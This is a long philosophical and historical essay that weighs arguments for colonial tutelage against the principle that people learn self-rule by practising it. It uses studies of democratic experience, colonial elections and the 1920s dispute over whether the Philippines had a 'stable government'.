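Ypi argues that colonialism is wrong because of the terms of the relationship it creates. She follows Kant in holding that separate political groups that come into contact should deal with each other as equals and make any common rules together. Colonizers instead impose their own rules. Ypi compares this with forced marriage. In her example, your parents have married you to a drunk who rules the household harshly. They regret it, end the marriage, and force you to marry a richer and more sophisticated man with a better reputation. The new husband is an improvement, but you still had no choice.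 For the same reason, Ypi does not think a state may annex a badly governed country on the grounds that it would govern it better. She also does not accept that cultural differences made equal terms impossible. William Penn negotiated successfully with the Lenape and Susquehannock in Pennsylvania, helped by mediators who had learned their customs.

Most people never consented to their own state either. Ypi answers that citizens are more like children in a family, who will one day take responsibility for running the household. This comparison does not fit tutelage, even though a tutor also promises that his pupils will take over. The citizens Ypi has in mind are equally subject to the laws and equally able to change them, while pupils under tutelage cannot change the laws until the promise is kept.

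The philosopher Laura Valentini objects that Ypi does not make clear who is denied equality. Van Wietmarschen's *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* (2018) sets out the objection as a dilemma. If the wrong is done to the colonized as individuals, a colonizer could apparently put it right by giving each of them an equal vote. If it is done to the group they form, Ypi needs to say which groups count, but she only assumes that indigenous societies do.

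Stilz gives an example of why equal votes may not be enough. In it, France overthrows Qaddafi in 2011, annexes Libya, governs it justly and gives every Libyan the same rights as other French citizens, including the vote. A referendum across the combined territory might even approve the annexation, because the French would outnumber the Libyans. Stilz thinks the Libyans would still have a claim to a country of their own. She points out that the Irish elected members of the British Parliament for more than a century, and that France gave adult Algerians full citizenship in the 1950s, yet most people regard both independence movements as just.

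Her explanation is that people are "makers" of their political institutions as well as "takers" who benefit from them. She would feel disrespected if a dean overruled her department's hiring decision, even if he imposed the candidate she preferred. On her view, a state rules legitimately only if it protects basic rights and a wide majority willingly affirm that they are part of it. She accepts that this can happen after a conquest, and thinks it did in Hawaii. She admits that objections to a reformed empire would be much weaker if most people felt, as Einstein reportedly did, that belonging to a state is like having a life insurance policy. She doubts that they do, and the number of people who risked prison or death for independence suggests she is right.

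Stilz's account keeps a version of the fitness test. A group has a strong claim to its own state only if it has the political capacity to build minimally just institutions. The bar is fairly low, because she requires security, subsistence and freedom of opinion rather than full democracy. Some group could still fail to meet it, and its claim to independence would then be weaker. But a foreign power would not gain the right to rule that group, because it would still need the group's members to affirm its government.

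Some philosophers do not accept that benevolent colonial rule would be wrong. According to Weltman, Margaret Moore thinks colonialism is only "contingently unjust". Weltman himself believes colonialism has always been wrong in practice, but that one can imagine cases where it would not be. If they are right, a colonial power's right to rule may depend on how well it governs.

### The case for competent rulers

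Bad government kills people, and having had a vote does little to make up for that. The philosopher Jason Brennan, as Rost summarizes him, argues that voters' demonstrated incompetence justifies restricting political participation. Allen Buchanan, in work that predates his writing with Agrawal, held that a state may rule if it credibly protects basic human rights by means that respect them. The state need not be democratic if democracy is not feasible or would threaten other rights. Stilz objects that this would allow a colonial government that met the same standard. Some people will accept that consequence, and they have a serious argument when the alternative is massacre or famine.

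But an argument for competent rulers does not by itself justify foreign rule. If incompetence is a reason to take away political power, it is a reason to take it from incompetent individuals, wherever they were born. Many people in the colony would pass a fair test of competence. Many voters in the ruling country would fail it, and so might a new district officer who cannot speak the local language. Brennan's reasoning would more naturally support government by the most competent local people than government by foreigners, unless hardly any local people were competent.

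The legal philosopher Joseph Raz comes closer to supplying the premise that Estlund said was missing. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. Someone crossing a glacier, for example, already has reason to avoid crevasses. If she is more likely to avoid them by obeying the guide than by using her own judgement, the guide has authority over her on the glacier. She need not understand why he turns left, provided she can assess his record.

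This could justify a good deal of obedience to foreign experts. If people want clean water, and an engineer's orders get it for them when their own plans do not, they have reason to obey her about water. It does not follow that they should let her run the schools or choose their allies. They may also have reasons to settle some questions themselves, even if they settle them worse than she would. As Rost notes, Raz limits his view to cases in which people can independently evaluate the authority's performance. His view therefore does not support the engineer's authority over people who cannot judge her work at all. People under tutelage often can judge it, since they know whether the water makes them ill, but then they could probably hire and dismiss her too.

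The case for acting without consent is strongest in emergencies. David Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* sets out Estlund's distinction between legitimacy and authority. A state has legitimacy if it may issue and enforce its commands, and authority if its commands create duties to obey. After a bus crash, a passenger who knows first aid may order the others away from leaking fuel and drag out anyone too dazed to move. They may even have a duty to do as she says. But this lasts only until the ambulance comes, and it does not let her decide where the survivors should live.

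Similarly, foreign troops who enter a country where no authority functions may guard hospitals and distribute food. Stilz thinks there was arguably a right to intervene in Libya in 2011, but not a right to annex it. Ypi allows desperate visitors to take land or resources they need, as long as they respect the residents' other rights, but denies that this need can be the basis of legitimate institutions. The same reasoning would allow a relief operation but not let the relief workers become a government. Rost, drawing on the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, notes that in practice emergency powers also tend to become normal and to expand. Foreigners may also think nobody is in charge because they have failed to recognize the people who are.

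Stilz's theory may allow a little more than relief. She thinks everyone has a duty to take part in some minimally just state, and she discounts the objections of people who refuse every feasible one. If a foreign administration were temporarily the only feasible state, it might be justified in governing people who objected to it. It would lose that justification as soon as they could form a minimally just government of their own, even if the foreign administration could still govern better.

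### If the tutor is wiser and kinder

Suppose the tutor is as wise and kind as he claims to be. Dahl's objection is then much weaker, though somebody still has to recognize such a person and find equally good successors. Kant's worry about imposed happiness is also less pressing, because a wise and kind tutor would know how much people disagree about happiness and would let them disagree. But his subjects would still have no rights against him, and Pettit's objection still applies for much the same reason. Estlund assumed from the start that the expert might be right, and Ypi and Stilz had a benign colonizer in mind, so their objections still apply too.

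A tutor could meet most of these objections by offering to help and letting the people refuse. They could take his advice, or put him in charge of the treasury under a contract they could end. If they accepted, he would have their consent and would need no readiness argument. If they refused, he could justify overruling them only by claiming that they were unfit to make that decision too.

None of this proves that ruling people without their consent is always the worst choice. Ypi explicitly leaves open whether it might sometimes be right to commit the wrong she describes to end a greater one. If a foreign government could prevent a famine only by taking over a country for a year, it might be right to do so. But the famine would be its only justification, so it would need a different reason to stay once people had enough to eat.

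## Whether being ruled by others teaches self-rule

A ruler who stays on after an emergency usually says he is teaching the people to govern themselves. People learn something under almost any government, so his claim is true only if they learn self-rule faster under him than they would by practising it. According to some of the best-known objections to readiness arguments, this is impossible because people learn to use freedom only by having it.

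### Learning by use

Kant made an early objection to readiness arguments in a footnote to *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793). He could not accept clever men's claims that a people struggling for civil freedom was not yet ripe for it, that a landowner's bondmen were not ready for freedom, or that mankind was not ripe for freedom of belief. If they were right, he wrote, freedom would never come, because we cannot "ripen to this freedom if we are not first of all placed therein". He admitted that the first attempts would be crude, and usually more painful and dangerous than life under the orders and care of others.

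Kant said he would not protest if rulers, constrained by the circumstances of their time, put freedom off until far in the future. But he objected to the principle that people who have once been in bonds are essentially unfit for freedom, and that their rulers may therefore go on withholding it. A governor who cancels an election because an enemy army has crossed the border no longer has that reason once the army leaves. But if he cancels it because the people lack the character for elections, his own rule may keep them from developing it.

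In an essay on Milton in the *Edinburgh Review* of August 1825, Macaulay mocked politicians who thought that no people ought to be free until it was fit to use its freedom. He compared them to the fool in an old story who refused to get into the water before he could swim. Macaulay was defending the English parliamentarians of the 1640s, whose enemies liked to list the crimes of the civil war. He admitted the crimes but blamed them on the old government, which had prohibited free discussion and kept the people ignorant. He thought a newly freed people was like a northern army camped in wine country, whose soldiers are drunk at first but after a few months are more sober than they ever were at home.

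Macaulay's argument is partly too easy. He wrote that the more violent the outrages, the surer he felt that a revolution had been necessary, so no revolution could go badly enough to count against his view. People also usually learn to swim in the shallow end, near somebody who can already swim, and a defender of tutelage can say that he is offering the same kind of help. But that defence requires him to let the people practise governing themselves. Macaulay himself later helped to govern Indians who had not elected him.

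Mill held a version of the same view, which is awkward for his defence of despotism. In the third chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government*, he argued that taking part in public business educates people. He believed that sitting in the law courts and the assembly had raised the average Athenian's intellect far above that of any other large population he knew of, and that jury service and parish offices had a similar but much smaller effect on the English lower middle class. Such work requires a man to weigh interests other than his own and apply rules meant for the general good. Without it, Mill thought, he comes to see his neighbours only as rivals.

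He also wrote that when a good despot does all of a people's thinking about public affairs, they stop caring about those affairs and in time lose the ability to think about them. He saw a "natural incompatibility" between subjection to the will of others and the virtues of self-government. In a country at all advanced, he considered a good despotism more harmful than a bad one because it sapped people's energy more, and he gave the example of Augustus, whose mild rule had prepared the Romans to put up with Tiberius.

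Mill did not strictly contradict himself, because he limited his praise of popular government to peoples who could sustain it and devoted his next chapter to those who could not. But he never explained why people at an earlier stage should learn so differently. If serving on a jury makes an English shopkeeper a better citizen, it is hard to see why an Indian shopkeeper would become one by obeying a magistrate. Mill even granted that people in an "Asiatic village" might have had considerable practice at governing their local affairs by popular means, and might have done it quite well. He thought they lacked any habit of dealing with interests that many villages shared. British rule could join the villages under one administration, but the villagers would get that habit only if they were allowed to help run it.

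### How a people can fail the test forever

Suppose a tutor sincerely wants to leave and has appointed honest examiners. He can still end up ruling forever:

1. He holds back power until the people can, for example, settle a dispute over taxes without violence and get a defeated government to leave office.
2. People acquire these abilities mainly by holding power.
3. The people holds no power, so it does not acquire them.
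4. The examiners find, correctly, that it lacks them.
5. The tutor stays, and the people goes into the next examination with no more practice than before.

The people in this story really is unready each time, and nobody has lied or marked unfairly. But the tutor's rule is part of the reason the people is unready, and he can mistake that unreadiness for a justification of his rule.

The weak point in the argument is the second step, which is true of only some abilities. A medical student can learn anatomy, and a clerk can learn bookkeeping, under any form of government. It is much harder to practice giving up an office one has never held. The third step may also be false. People without official power can still run a trade union, a church or a nationalist party, and they will learn a good deal about politics from doing so. The argument therefore applies most strongly where the rulers forbid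 such organizations.

The argument also does not show that immediate self-rule would succeed. A people might take power, suffer a coup within a year, and get no more practice than it had under the tutor. We need evidence to determine how often that happens and whether time under a tutor makes it less likely.

### What people learn from living in a democracy

Nobody can observe how a people ruled by others would have done without that rule. So researchers have instead studied whether living in a democracy leads people to support it, and whether democracies last longer in countries with more experience of democracy.

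Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln (2015), in *On the endogeneity of political preferences*, used 380,000 individual survey answers collected in 104 countries between 1994 and 2013. They compared people in the same country and year who had lived under democracy for different lengths of time, so differences between countries could not produce the result. The longer people had lived under democracy, the more they supported it. About 8.5 more years of democracy went with the same increase in support as having a secondary rather than a primary education.

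This fits Kant and Macaulay, but Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln said in Goethe University Frankfurt's *Love for democracy takes time* that the effect does not depend on the kind of government, and that autocracies also gain support over time. If so, a tutor who rules without elections may be getting people used to living without them, even if his schools teach about parliaments.

*(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support* (Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues, 2022) used a larger sample of about 540,000 people in 113 countries, surveyed between 1981 and 2018. The surveys asked, among other things, how people felt about rule by the army, a strong leader or experts. The researchers compared age groups within each country with one another and with the same age groups elsewhere. Twenty more years of democracy raised support for it by about 8 per cent of a standard deviation. This is not a large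 effect, and the researchers estimated that it roughly equals the gap in support between Hong Kong and mainland China.

The researchers ran several checks on whether democracy was the cause. Democracy in the years before a person's birth made no difference to that person's views, as one would expect if people learn from their own experience. Among immigrants, the years they had lived under democracy before moving had similar effects.

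Nearly all of the effect came from successful democracies, meaning those that had delivered economic growth, political stability and public services. Living in an unsuccessful democracy did not increase support for democracy. This finding helps defenders of tutelage. If a new state cannot pay its teachers or keep the peace, its citizens may learn that democracy does not work, and it might have been better to wait until the state could do both. Macaulay expected a few bad years to cure themselves, and the finding is a reason to doubt that they always will.

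But Acemoglu and colleagues did not find that successful government without democracy had a similar effect. A ruler who provides economic growth and good sanitation may earn gratitude, but on this evidence does not build support for self-government. Self-rule also requires practical skills, such as drawing up a budget, which people can lack even if they firmly believe in elections.

In *Democratic Capital*, Persson and Tabellini (2006) studied what happened to governments in about 150 countries over 150 years, rather than what people told interviewers. They defined democratic capital as a country's own past experience of democracy together with the amount of democracy among its neighbours. Countries with more of it were less likely to lose democracy and more likely to leave autocracy. In slides they presented in September 2006, they described this capital as building up under democracy and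 depreciating outside it. If colonial rule has the same effect as other undemocratic government, a people that had some experience of governing itself beforehand would lose some of this capital with each year of colonial rule.

The role of neighbours counts against the strictest form of Kant's claim, since it suggests that people can learn something about freedom by watching others use it. Some of what looks like learning, however, could be selection. Persson and Tabellini (2009) argued in the published version of *Democratic Capital* that democracy has different effects in different countries, and that countries sort themselves into regimes accordingly. Democracy may last in some places because it suits them, and those places will then have long experience of it.

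### Elections under colonial rule

Studies of former colonies bear more directly on tutelage, because some colonial governments let their subjects vote and others did not. Lee and Paine (2024), in *Colonial Origins of Democracy and Dictatorship*, examined 107 countries that gained independence from a Western power. All but eight had held at least one national election under colonial rule, but some of these elections mattered much more than others.

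Colonies with several decades of at least minimally competitive elections usually became durable democracies. In many others, the first election came less than ten years before independence, or earlier elections were for an assembly with almost no power. Elected government in these countries often did not last. Soldiers soon ended it in Uganda, as did the incumbent in Ivory Coast. Where the colonizer had allowed no meaningful elections, a durable authoritarian government usually followed, led by former rebels in Angola and by a monarch in Kuwait.

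Lee and Paine (2024) explain how early elections could have had this effect in *Postcolonial Persistence*, a chapter of the same book. At first only a tiny part of the population voted, but later reforms extended the vote. Over the decades, parties became established organizations whose leaders were used to competing for office. After independence, those parties and leaders stood in the way of generals and presidents who wanted to take over.

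Bjørnskov and Rode (2021), in *Late colonial antecedents of modern democracy*, reached a similar conclusion from different material. They used information on colonies just after the Second World War from the *Statesman's Yearbook*, an annual reference work. Colonies that had representative bodies in the late colonial period were more likely to be stable democracies in recent decades. Neither the size of the European population nor the presence of colleges or universities appeared to matter. This bears on the training premise because it allows a comparison between instruction in colleges and practice in representative bodies. But a college might train only a few dozen people a year, many for jobs outside government, so the comparison does not test the best teaching a tutor could provide.

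*Democratic colonies and modern democracy*, a post on the Danish blog Punditokraterne about the study, reports that 30 of the 39 countries that were democratic before independence are democratic today (77 per cent), compared with 7 of the 36 that were not (19 per cent). It adds that the colonial authorities had to keep their "fingers off the elections".

Tutelage deserves some credit. India and Jamaica held their early elections while Britain still governed them, and people there learned to run parties before they had to run a state. But they learned through supervised practice, and Kant and Macaulay would not have been surprised that it worked. This practice also did not usually begin as part of a plan to train them. According to Lee and Paine, a non-white middle class that spoke the colonizer's language emerged in both countries in the nineteenth century and lobbied for representation.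 Colonial schooling may well have helped to produce this class, but its members asked for power before the government had decided they were ready for it. Mill had noticed the same thing in France, where the Jesuits had educated the leading philosophers of the Enlightenment. He thought that any real education would make people want to control their own affairs.

After 1945, the threat of revolt became another reason for concessions, because rebels could now hope for help from abroad. Colonial governments extended the vote quickly, and the resulting institutions were often poorly established. It is at least as plausible that Ugandans needed meaningful elections twenty years earlier as that they needed another twenty years of tutelage. The British could have held those elections without extending their rule.

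This evidence does not establish that colonial elections caused later democracy. Elections came early where a colony already had people who could organize a campaign and argue with officials in London, and such people might have built a democracy anyway. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had long experience of colonial elections, but most of the voters were European settlers, and settlers routinely repressed non-whites who sought political rights. Elections in those colonies are therefore not evidence that tutelage teaches colonized people to rule themselves.

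The colonizers also did not choose territories at random. Hariri (2012), in *The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood*, argues that strong precolonial states impeded European settlement and institutions, and that autocracy was more likely to survive where such states existed. A researcher who compares a colony of this kind with one that Europeans settled and remade will find many differences besides the colonizer's teaching.

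The colonizer's nationality seems to have mattered for a while. Lee and Paine (2019), in *British colonialism and democracy*, found that former British colonies were considerably more democratic than other countries just after independence, but that the gap had largely disappeared by the post-Cold War period. They do not think a superior British culture can explain this pattern. The later book points to politics in the ruling country. Governments with strong parliaments at home were more willing to allow elections in their colonies, while authoritarian ones refused them altogether, partly because they feared inspiring their opposition at home. Wilkinson and Onorato (2014), in *Colonial Democratic Legacies*, argue that comparing one empire with another is not enough, because institutions varied enormously within each empire and over time. The claim that the British taught democracy is therefore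 too broad to be much use, even where the averages support it.

### Income and the islands

Some people think a new democracy mostly needs money. Acemoglu and colleagues trace the idea to the political scientist Seymour Martin Lipset, who linked democracy to economic modernization in 1959. In 2000, Adam Przeworski and his co-authors went further and claimed that high-income countries do not suffer coups. If they were right, a tutor could try to justify his rule by arguing that he will make the people richer than they would make themselves, and that their democracy will then be safe.

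Some evidence for the first step comes from islands. *Colonialism and Modern Income* (Feyrer and Sacerdote, 2009) compared 81 small islands that Europeans had colonized at various dates between 1492 and 1916. Islands that had been colonies for longer had higher incomes in 2000, even after allowing for their size and latitude. Colonizers might have gone first to the most promising islands, so Feyrer and Sacerdote also looked at differences in colonial history that came from the wind. Prevailing winds brought sailing ships to some islands sooner, and they argue that those winds have no direct effect on income now. If so, these differences are close to accidental. The relationship between longer colonial rule and higher income held when they relied on them.

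This is a clever design, and it deals with selection better than most studies of colonialism do. But the study measures income, and an island can be rich and still have no experience of governing itself. It also cannot separate the effect of teaching from the other effects of colonial rule. Sugar plantations dominated many of the earliest colonies, and an early start meant more years of trade with an empire. On many of those islands, most people today descend from slaves the planters brought there. The people whom the colonizers first met are mostly gone, so if the islands are now richer than others, that does not show that a people improved under a tutor.

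The effect was also slow. The 2006 version of *Colonialism and Modern Income* (Feyrer and Sacerdote) found that each extra century as a colony went with an income about 45 per cent higher. That is less than 0.4 per cent a year, and at that rate an island would need about 187 years of colonial rule to become twice as rich as a similar island without it. The paper also found that years after 1700 did more for income than earlier ones. Even so, few defenders of tutelage have asked for as long as 187 years.

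The second step, from income to safe democracy, is disputed. Rich and poor countries also differ in other ways, such as their history and institutions. Acemoglu and colleagues cite earlier work by Acemoglu and others that tried to remove these differences, in effect by comparing each country with itself at other times. In that comparison, income was no longer related to democracy or its survival. Persson and Tabellini, however, found signs that higher income does make democracy more stable. They also thought the influence ran both ways, because experience of democracy made successful coups less likely, and stability helped growth.

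India is the usual counterexample to the claim that countries must get rich before they can be democratic. Lee and Paine list India and Jamaica among the countries that have been democracies for more than half a century without many of the supposed prerequisites. These two cases show that poverty alone is not a good enough reason to say that a people cannot govern itself. They can't refute a general tendency, however, and poor democracies may well be at greater risk.

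### Whether order has to come first

A more careful defender of tutelage argues that institutions have to come in the right order, not that people must wait until they are rich. The political scientist Samuel Huntington wrote in 1968, in a line that Hariri quotes, that "Authority has to exist before it can be limited." If nobody can collect taxes or make soldiers obey orders, an election decides very little and may make things worse. Where courts and police are weak, a candidate can win votes by frightening one group about another, and the losers, who have good reason to fear the winners, may decide that fighting is safer than waiting for the next election.

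Mill thought that most members of the Greek assembly of his day were chasing government jobs and did little for good government, but that they still helped keep the press free and the idea of popular rights alive. He believed Greece could tolerate such members because it had a hereditary king, so nobody was competing for the highest office. He expected that without a hereditary king, Greece would have the constant revolutions and civil wars he saw in Spanish America.

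The quick collapse of so many elected governments after independence gives this argument real force, and Macaulay's confidence that people will learn to reason "in a few years" is not an adequate reply. But a defender of tutelage must also show that a ruler who does not face elections will build the institutions that elections need. An obedient army and an efficient tax office are useful to such a ruler, while independent courts and a free press get in his way. He may therefore build the authority that Huntington wanted without ever limiting it.

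Hariri's findings are a problem for the view that authority should come first. Countries that had effective states of their own before Europeans arrived were more likely to remain autocratic. This was partly because Europeans transplanted fewer institutions there, so the findings don't isolate the effect of having an early state. Still, building a state early did not reliably lead to democracy.

A country can also build its state and its elections together. It can elect councils to control roads and schools while it is still training judges, then widen the councils' powers as its courts improve. This responds to the danger of early elections without postponing all of them until the state is finished. India and Jamaica came closer to this pattern than to either extreme. Where outsiders have introduced elections quickly, the results have been mixed. Lee and Paine note that Western efforts to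 promote democracy in the 1990s and 2000s generally got countries to hold multi-party elections, but not to become full democracies.

### Sharing power and teaching without it

A simple model with invented numbers shows why it matters how much power a people holds. Suppose a people needs 30 points of political skill to govern itself and starts with none. Running its whole government for a year adds 5 points, and running part of it adds proportionately less. Each year it also loses a tenth of its skill as experienced people retire or die. Any teaching by the tutor adds 1 point a year.

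| Share of government the people runs | Years to reach 30 points without teaching | Years with teaching |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never |
| Half | Never | 19 |
| Four-fifths | 14 | 9 |
| All | 9 | 7 |

Skill stops growing when the yearly loss equals the yearly gain. This happens at 10 points for a people who are taught but given no power, however long the lessons continue, and at 25 for a people who run half the government without being taught. A tutor who hands over some power and then no more can therefore hold a people just below the standard he has set, so a gradual transfer has to continue if they are to reach it.

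Teaching helps in every row where the people has some power, and a defender of tutelage may say that 1 point a year is too low a value for it. If teaching were worth more than 3 points a year, lessons alone would eventually be enough. That may be realistic for bookkeeping or engineering. Belgium trained very few Congolese for senior government posts before independence, and voting could not have made up for that. But 3 points seems far too high for the habit of leaving office after a defeat, and the evidence from colonial assemblies suggests that practice does more than lessons to form it.

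The model also depends on a people being able to keep governing itself while it is still learning. Uganda's elected government did not last long enough for Ugandans to learn much from it, and this is the best reason to start with limited powers. But those powers have to be real. If a council controls the school budget and spends it badly, its members have to explain to angry parents why the roof leaks. If a governor can cancel any vote he dislikes, members learn to make speeches and guess what he wants, and they can blame him when things go wrong. The American government of the Philippines let Filipinos hold a growing share of offices under its supervision, which gave them at least some practice in governing.

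Mill imagined a despot who allowed a free press, left local affairs to local people and consulted elected councils, but kept the final say. He thought this arrangement would be unstable because the public would sooner or later disagree with the despot. The despot would then have to give way and cease to be a despot, suppress the opinion he had encouraged, or face a lasting quarrel that he would eventually lose. A ruler who shares real power with a people to prepare them for self-rule should expect them to ask for the rest before he thinks they are ready, and he can't treat the demand itself as evidence that they are not.

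## How fitness was tested and who did the judging

Mill gave no procedure for deciding whether a people met his three conditions. Later governments wrote conditions into treaties and statutes and sent commissions to investigate. In the Philippines and India, the government that set the conditions also judged whether the people had met them, and it would have to leave if they had.

### The standard of civilization

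Nineteenth-century lawyers in Europe and America generally held that only civilized states had full rights under international law. Historians call their test the standard of civilization. The lawyers never settled on one list, but most expected a state to keep order, run courts under published laws, protect the lives and property of foreigners, exchange diplomats and keep its treaties. A state that fell short could still make treaties, though usually on worse terms. In China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire, Western powers insisted on extraterritoriality, under which their own consuls, rather than local courts, tried their citizens.

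Japan accepted treaties of this kind in the 1850s and spent decades trying to get out of them. It adopted a constitution, reorganized its courts and wrote new legal codes, largely on French and German models. In 1894 Britain agreed to give up its courts in Japan, and the other powers followed. So a non-European people could meet a standard that Europeans had set and judged, even though the Europeans benefited from deciding that it fell short.

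Japan is only a limited guide to colonies, however. It already governed itself, so it could change its own laws and negotiate its own treaties, while a colony that wanted to prove its fitness had to use whatever powers its ruler allowed it. Japan was also building a modern army and navy, with which it defeated China and then Russia, and it is hard to tell how much of its recognition came from its courts and how much from its military strength.

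### "A stable government" in the Philippines

Filipino revolutionaries had already declared independence when the United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898, and the Americans fought them until 1902. Churchill (1981) recounts in *The Philippine Independence Missions to the United States (1919-1934)* that American officials described their purpose as tutelage even during the war. The Filipinos had set up a republic before anyone examined their fitness to run one, though the war gave them little chance to show how well they could run it.

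In 1902 Congress ordered a census of the Philippines, to begin once the fighting stopped. According to the text reproduced by the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the census was meant partly to inform Washington about the people's "capacity, fitness, and readiness". But counts of schoolchildren and farms are poor evidence of whether politicians will accept losing an election.

The preamble to the U.S. Congress's *An Act to Declare the Purpose of the People* (1916), known as the Jones Act, made a more definite promise that the United States would recognize Philippine independence "as soon as a stable government can be established therein". The act gave Filipinos an elected legislature with two chambers, and according to its preamble, they would prepare for independence by using governmental powers. This was consistent with Kant's and Macaulay's view that people learn to use freedom by having it.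 But Congress did not define a stable government or appoint anyone to certify that one existed.

Congress had come close to setting a date for Philippine independence instead. According to Churchill, the Senate approved the Clarke Amendment, which would have required the president to grant independence two to four years after the act passed. The House blocked it by a very small margin. If the House had approved it, the Philippines would have been independent by 1920.

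Francis Burton Harrison, a Democrat and the governor general at the time, moved Filipinos into government jobs very quickly. Country Studies, a reference series, counts 2,623 American and 6,363 Filipino officials in 1913. By 1921 there were 614 Americans and 13,240 Filipinos, so the American share had fallen from about 29 per cent to 4 per cent.

In 1919 Harrison told a congressional committee that the islands now had a stable government. He meant a government that the people had elected and supported, and that could keep order and meet its international obligations. He took this definition from earlier American statements, including President McKinley's conditions for recognizing an independent Cuba.

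President Wilson passed the verdict on to Congress in December 1920. Wilson (1920) wrote in *Eighth Annual Message* that the Filipinos had "succeeded in maintaining a stable government" and that it was now "our liberty and our duty" to grant them independence. He gave the subject two sentences near the end of the message and offered no evidence. His party had just lost the presidential election, and Congress did not act on his recommendation.

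### The Wood-Forbes mission

Wilson's Republican successor, Warren Harding, thought Congress had held back because it had heard conflicting evidence. In March 1921 he chose General Leonard Wood and W. Cameron Forbes, governor general of the Philippines until 1913, to investigate. The Special Mission to the Philippine Islands (1922) visited 48 of the 49 provinces in four months and held meetings in 449 cities and towns.

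John Weeks, the Secretary of War, told the two men to find out whether officials were competent and reasonably faithful to their trust, whether the courts were impartial and the elections honest, and whether the losers generally accepted the results. He asked what had happened to schools, health and public works as Filipinos took them over, and how the government had treated the Muslim and pagan minorities. He also asked whether the economy could survive if American tariffs treated Philippine goods as foreign, and whether stronger neighbours might seize the islands' unused land. He warned the men not to demand perfection.

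A people deciding on its own independence would want answers to most of these questions. But they covered much more than Harrison's definition, and Weeks gave only vague guidance on how good the answers had to be. The mission's findings look quite different under Harrison's narrower test.

| What Harrison's definition required | What the mission found |
|---|---|
| A government that the people elect and support | Voters cast 672,122 ballots in 1919, and losing parties generally accepted the results quietly. Some 350 election-fraud cases were still before the courts. |
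| Ability to keep order | Public order was excellent, apart from minor disturbances in Muslim areas. The constabulary was dependable and efficient. |
| Ability to meet international obligations | The government's venture into banking had been disastrous, but the public debt was small and the islands' credit should be easy to restore. |

Wood and Forbes wrote that no people under another's friendly tutelage had made so much progress in so short a time, but they concluded that the government was "not reasonably free from those underlying causes which result in the destruction of government". About 50,000 cases were pending in the courts, and many people suspected that family and political influence decided the outcome. The roads were wearing out. Politics had entered the civil service, which had become less efficient since 1913, and the islands could not defend themselves.

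The mission blamed these failures on lack of experience and, above all, lack of inspection, rather than on "essential incapacity". It held American governors general ultimately responsible for choosing and supervising senior officials, so part of the case against Filipino readiness rested on an American's poor supervision. The mission wanted to leave things as they were until Filipinos had time to "absorb and thoroughly master the powers already in their hands". It also recommended restoring the lost powers of the governor general, an office Wood soon took up, if necessary by having Congress annul Philippine laws.

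### What changed between the two verdicts

The mission's report came only ten months after Wilson's message. The islands cannot have changed much in that time, but Wood and Forbes had examined them far more closely than Wilson had, and had documented serious problems that he did not mention.

The standard had changed too, as Filipinos pointed out at once. In *The Filipinos' Answer to the Wood-Forbes Report*, de Veyra (1922), one of the islands' two delegates in Washington, presented Congress with a long reply by Maximo Kalaw, a dean at the University of the Philippines. Kalaw argued that "stable government" already had a fairly settled meaning when Congress used it in 1916. The League of Nations also required new members to have a stable government, and it had admitted Austria, Bulgaria, Costa Rica and Finland. He thought the Philippines compared well with them. He also addressed the old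 standard of civilization, arguing that Filipino judges already tried foreigners, so nobody would need extraterritorial courts.

Wood reportedly told an audience in Manila that a stable government required civic courage, adequate hospitals all over the islands, a common language and the organization to defend the country, among many other things. Kalaw replied that France had not been able to repel the Germans by itself. De Veyra and his fellow delegate, Isauro Gabaldon, made a similar point about the crowded courts, noting that a handful of American federal district courts had reported 63,844 pending cases between them.

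Kalaw's best objection was to the mission's use of 1913 as a standard. Weeks had told the mission not to judge Filipinos by other countries, so it judged them by their own past and called 1913, when Forbes led the administration, "the period of greatest efficiency". Wood had not been in the islands then, so the comparison depended on Forbes, who was in effect judging his rival's work against his own. Kalaw added that a government of appointed outsiders will often be more efficient than an elected one, because it has no voters to please. If so, a people may do worse on a test of efficiency because it has begun to govern itself.

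Comparing conditions with those of 1913 was still a reasonable way to measure the effect of the rapid transfer on roads and land offices, and Kalaw admitted that Filipinos had made their greatest blunders in finance. But he said there had been blunders under the old system too, and they had been hidden. By Harrison's figures, the government spent 7 million pesos more than its income in 1913, and nobody openly told the Filipinos. The legislature had since introduced a proper budget, but the mission said little about it except that its form was good.

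Kalaw's comparison with new members of the League also overlooks that the League was deciding whether to admit states that already existed, while the United States was deciding whether to withdraw its protection. Nobody expected Finland to return to Russian rule if it failed. The United States could reasonably want more evidence than the League did, but not complete mastery. Asked when Filipinos would "thoroughly master" their powers, Kalaw answered "Never", since even the world's leading democracies had not.

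The favourable verdict had a similar flaw, because Wilson relied on Harrison, who was reporting on his own administration. In September 1921 Harrison still said that the Filipinos had met the condition in the Jones Act. In practice, each party had sent its own former or current governor to say whether the Democrats had governed the islands well. The Atlantic's *The Philippines* (1926) described American policy there as party policy that changed radically whenever power changed hands in Washington.

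A Reuter telegram from Manila, in Papers Past's *Future of Philippines*, was already predicting on 25 July 1921 that the mission would recommend keeping the islands. Wood and Forbes had by then been travelling for more than two months, so this does not prove that they had made up their minds before they arrived. On the whole, though, the changes of judge and standard explain more of the difference between the verdicts than any change in the islands does.

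### How a judge's own costs set the bar

Even honest judges with identical evidence can reach opposite verdicts. As an illustration, suppose a judge thinks the probability that a people is fit is p. Handing over power too early, to an unfit people, costs him a. Withholding it from a fit people costs him b. His expected cost is (1 − p)a if he hands over and pb if he does not. Handing over is the better choice for him only when (1 − p)a is less than pb, which works out as:

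p > a/(a + b)

- If the two mistakes cost him the same, he needs a probability above 0.5.
- If wrongly withholding power costs him only a tenth as much as handing it over too early, he needs about 0.91.
- If staying pays him, b is negative. He would then rather stay even if he were certain that the people was fit, so no evidence is enough.

A judge who thinks the people is 80 per cent likely to be fit will hand over power in the first case and refuse in the second, and he may be honest about the evidence in both.

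Weeks's instructions set a very high bar in this way. He wrote that the decision might involve "the very life of the Filipino people as a people", and that it would be difficult to measure what correcting a mistake would require. He called the pleasure of the present generation of Filipinos "a minor satisfaction", which makes a very large and b very small. Kalaw objected to this passage because it allowed Washington to disregard what living Filipinos wanted. They would have put b much higher, since they had to live without independence.

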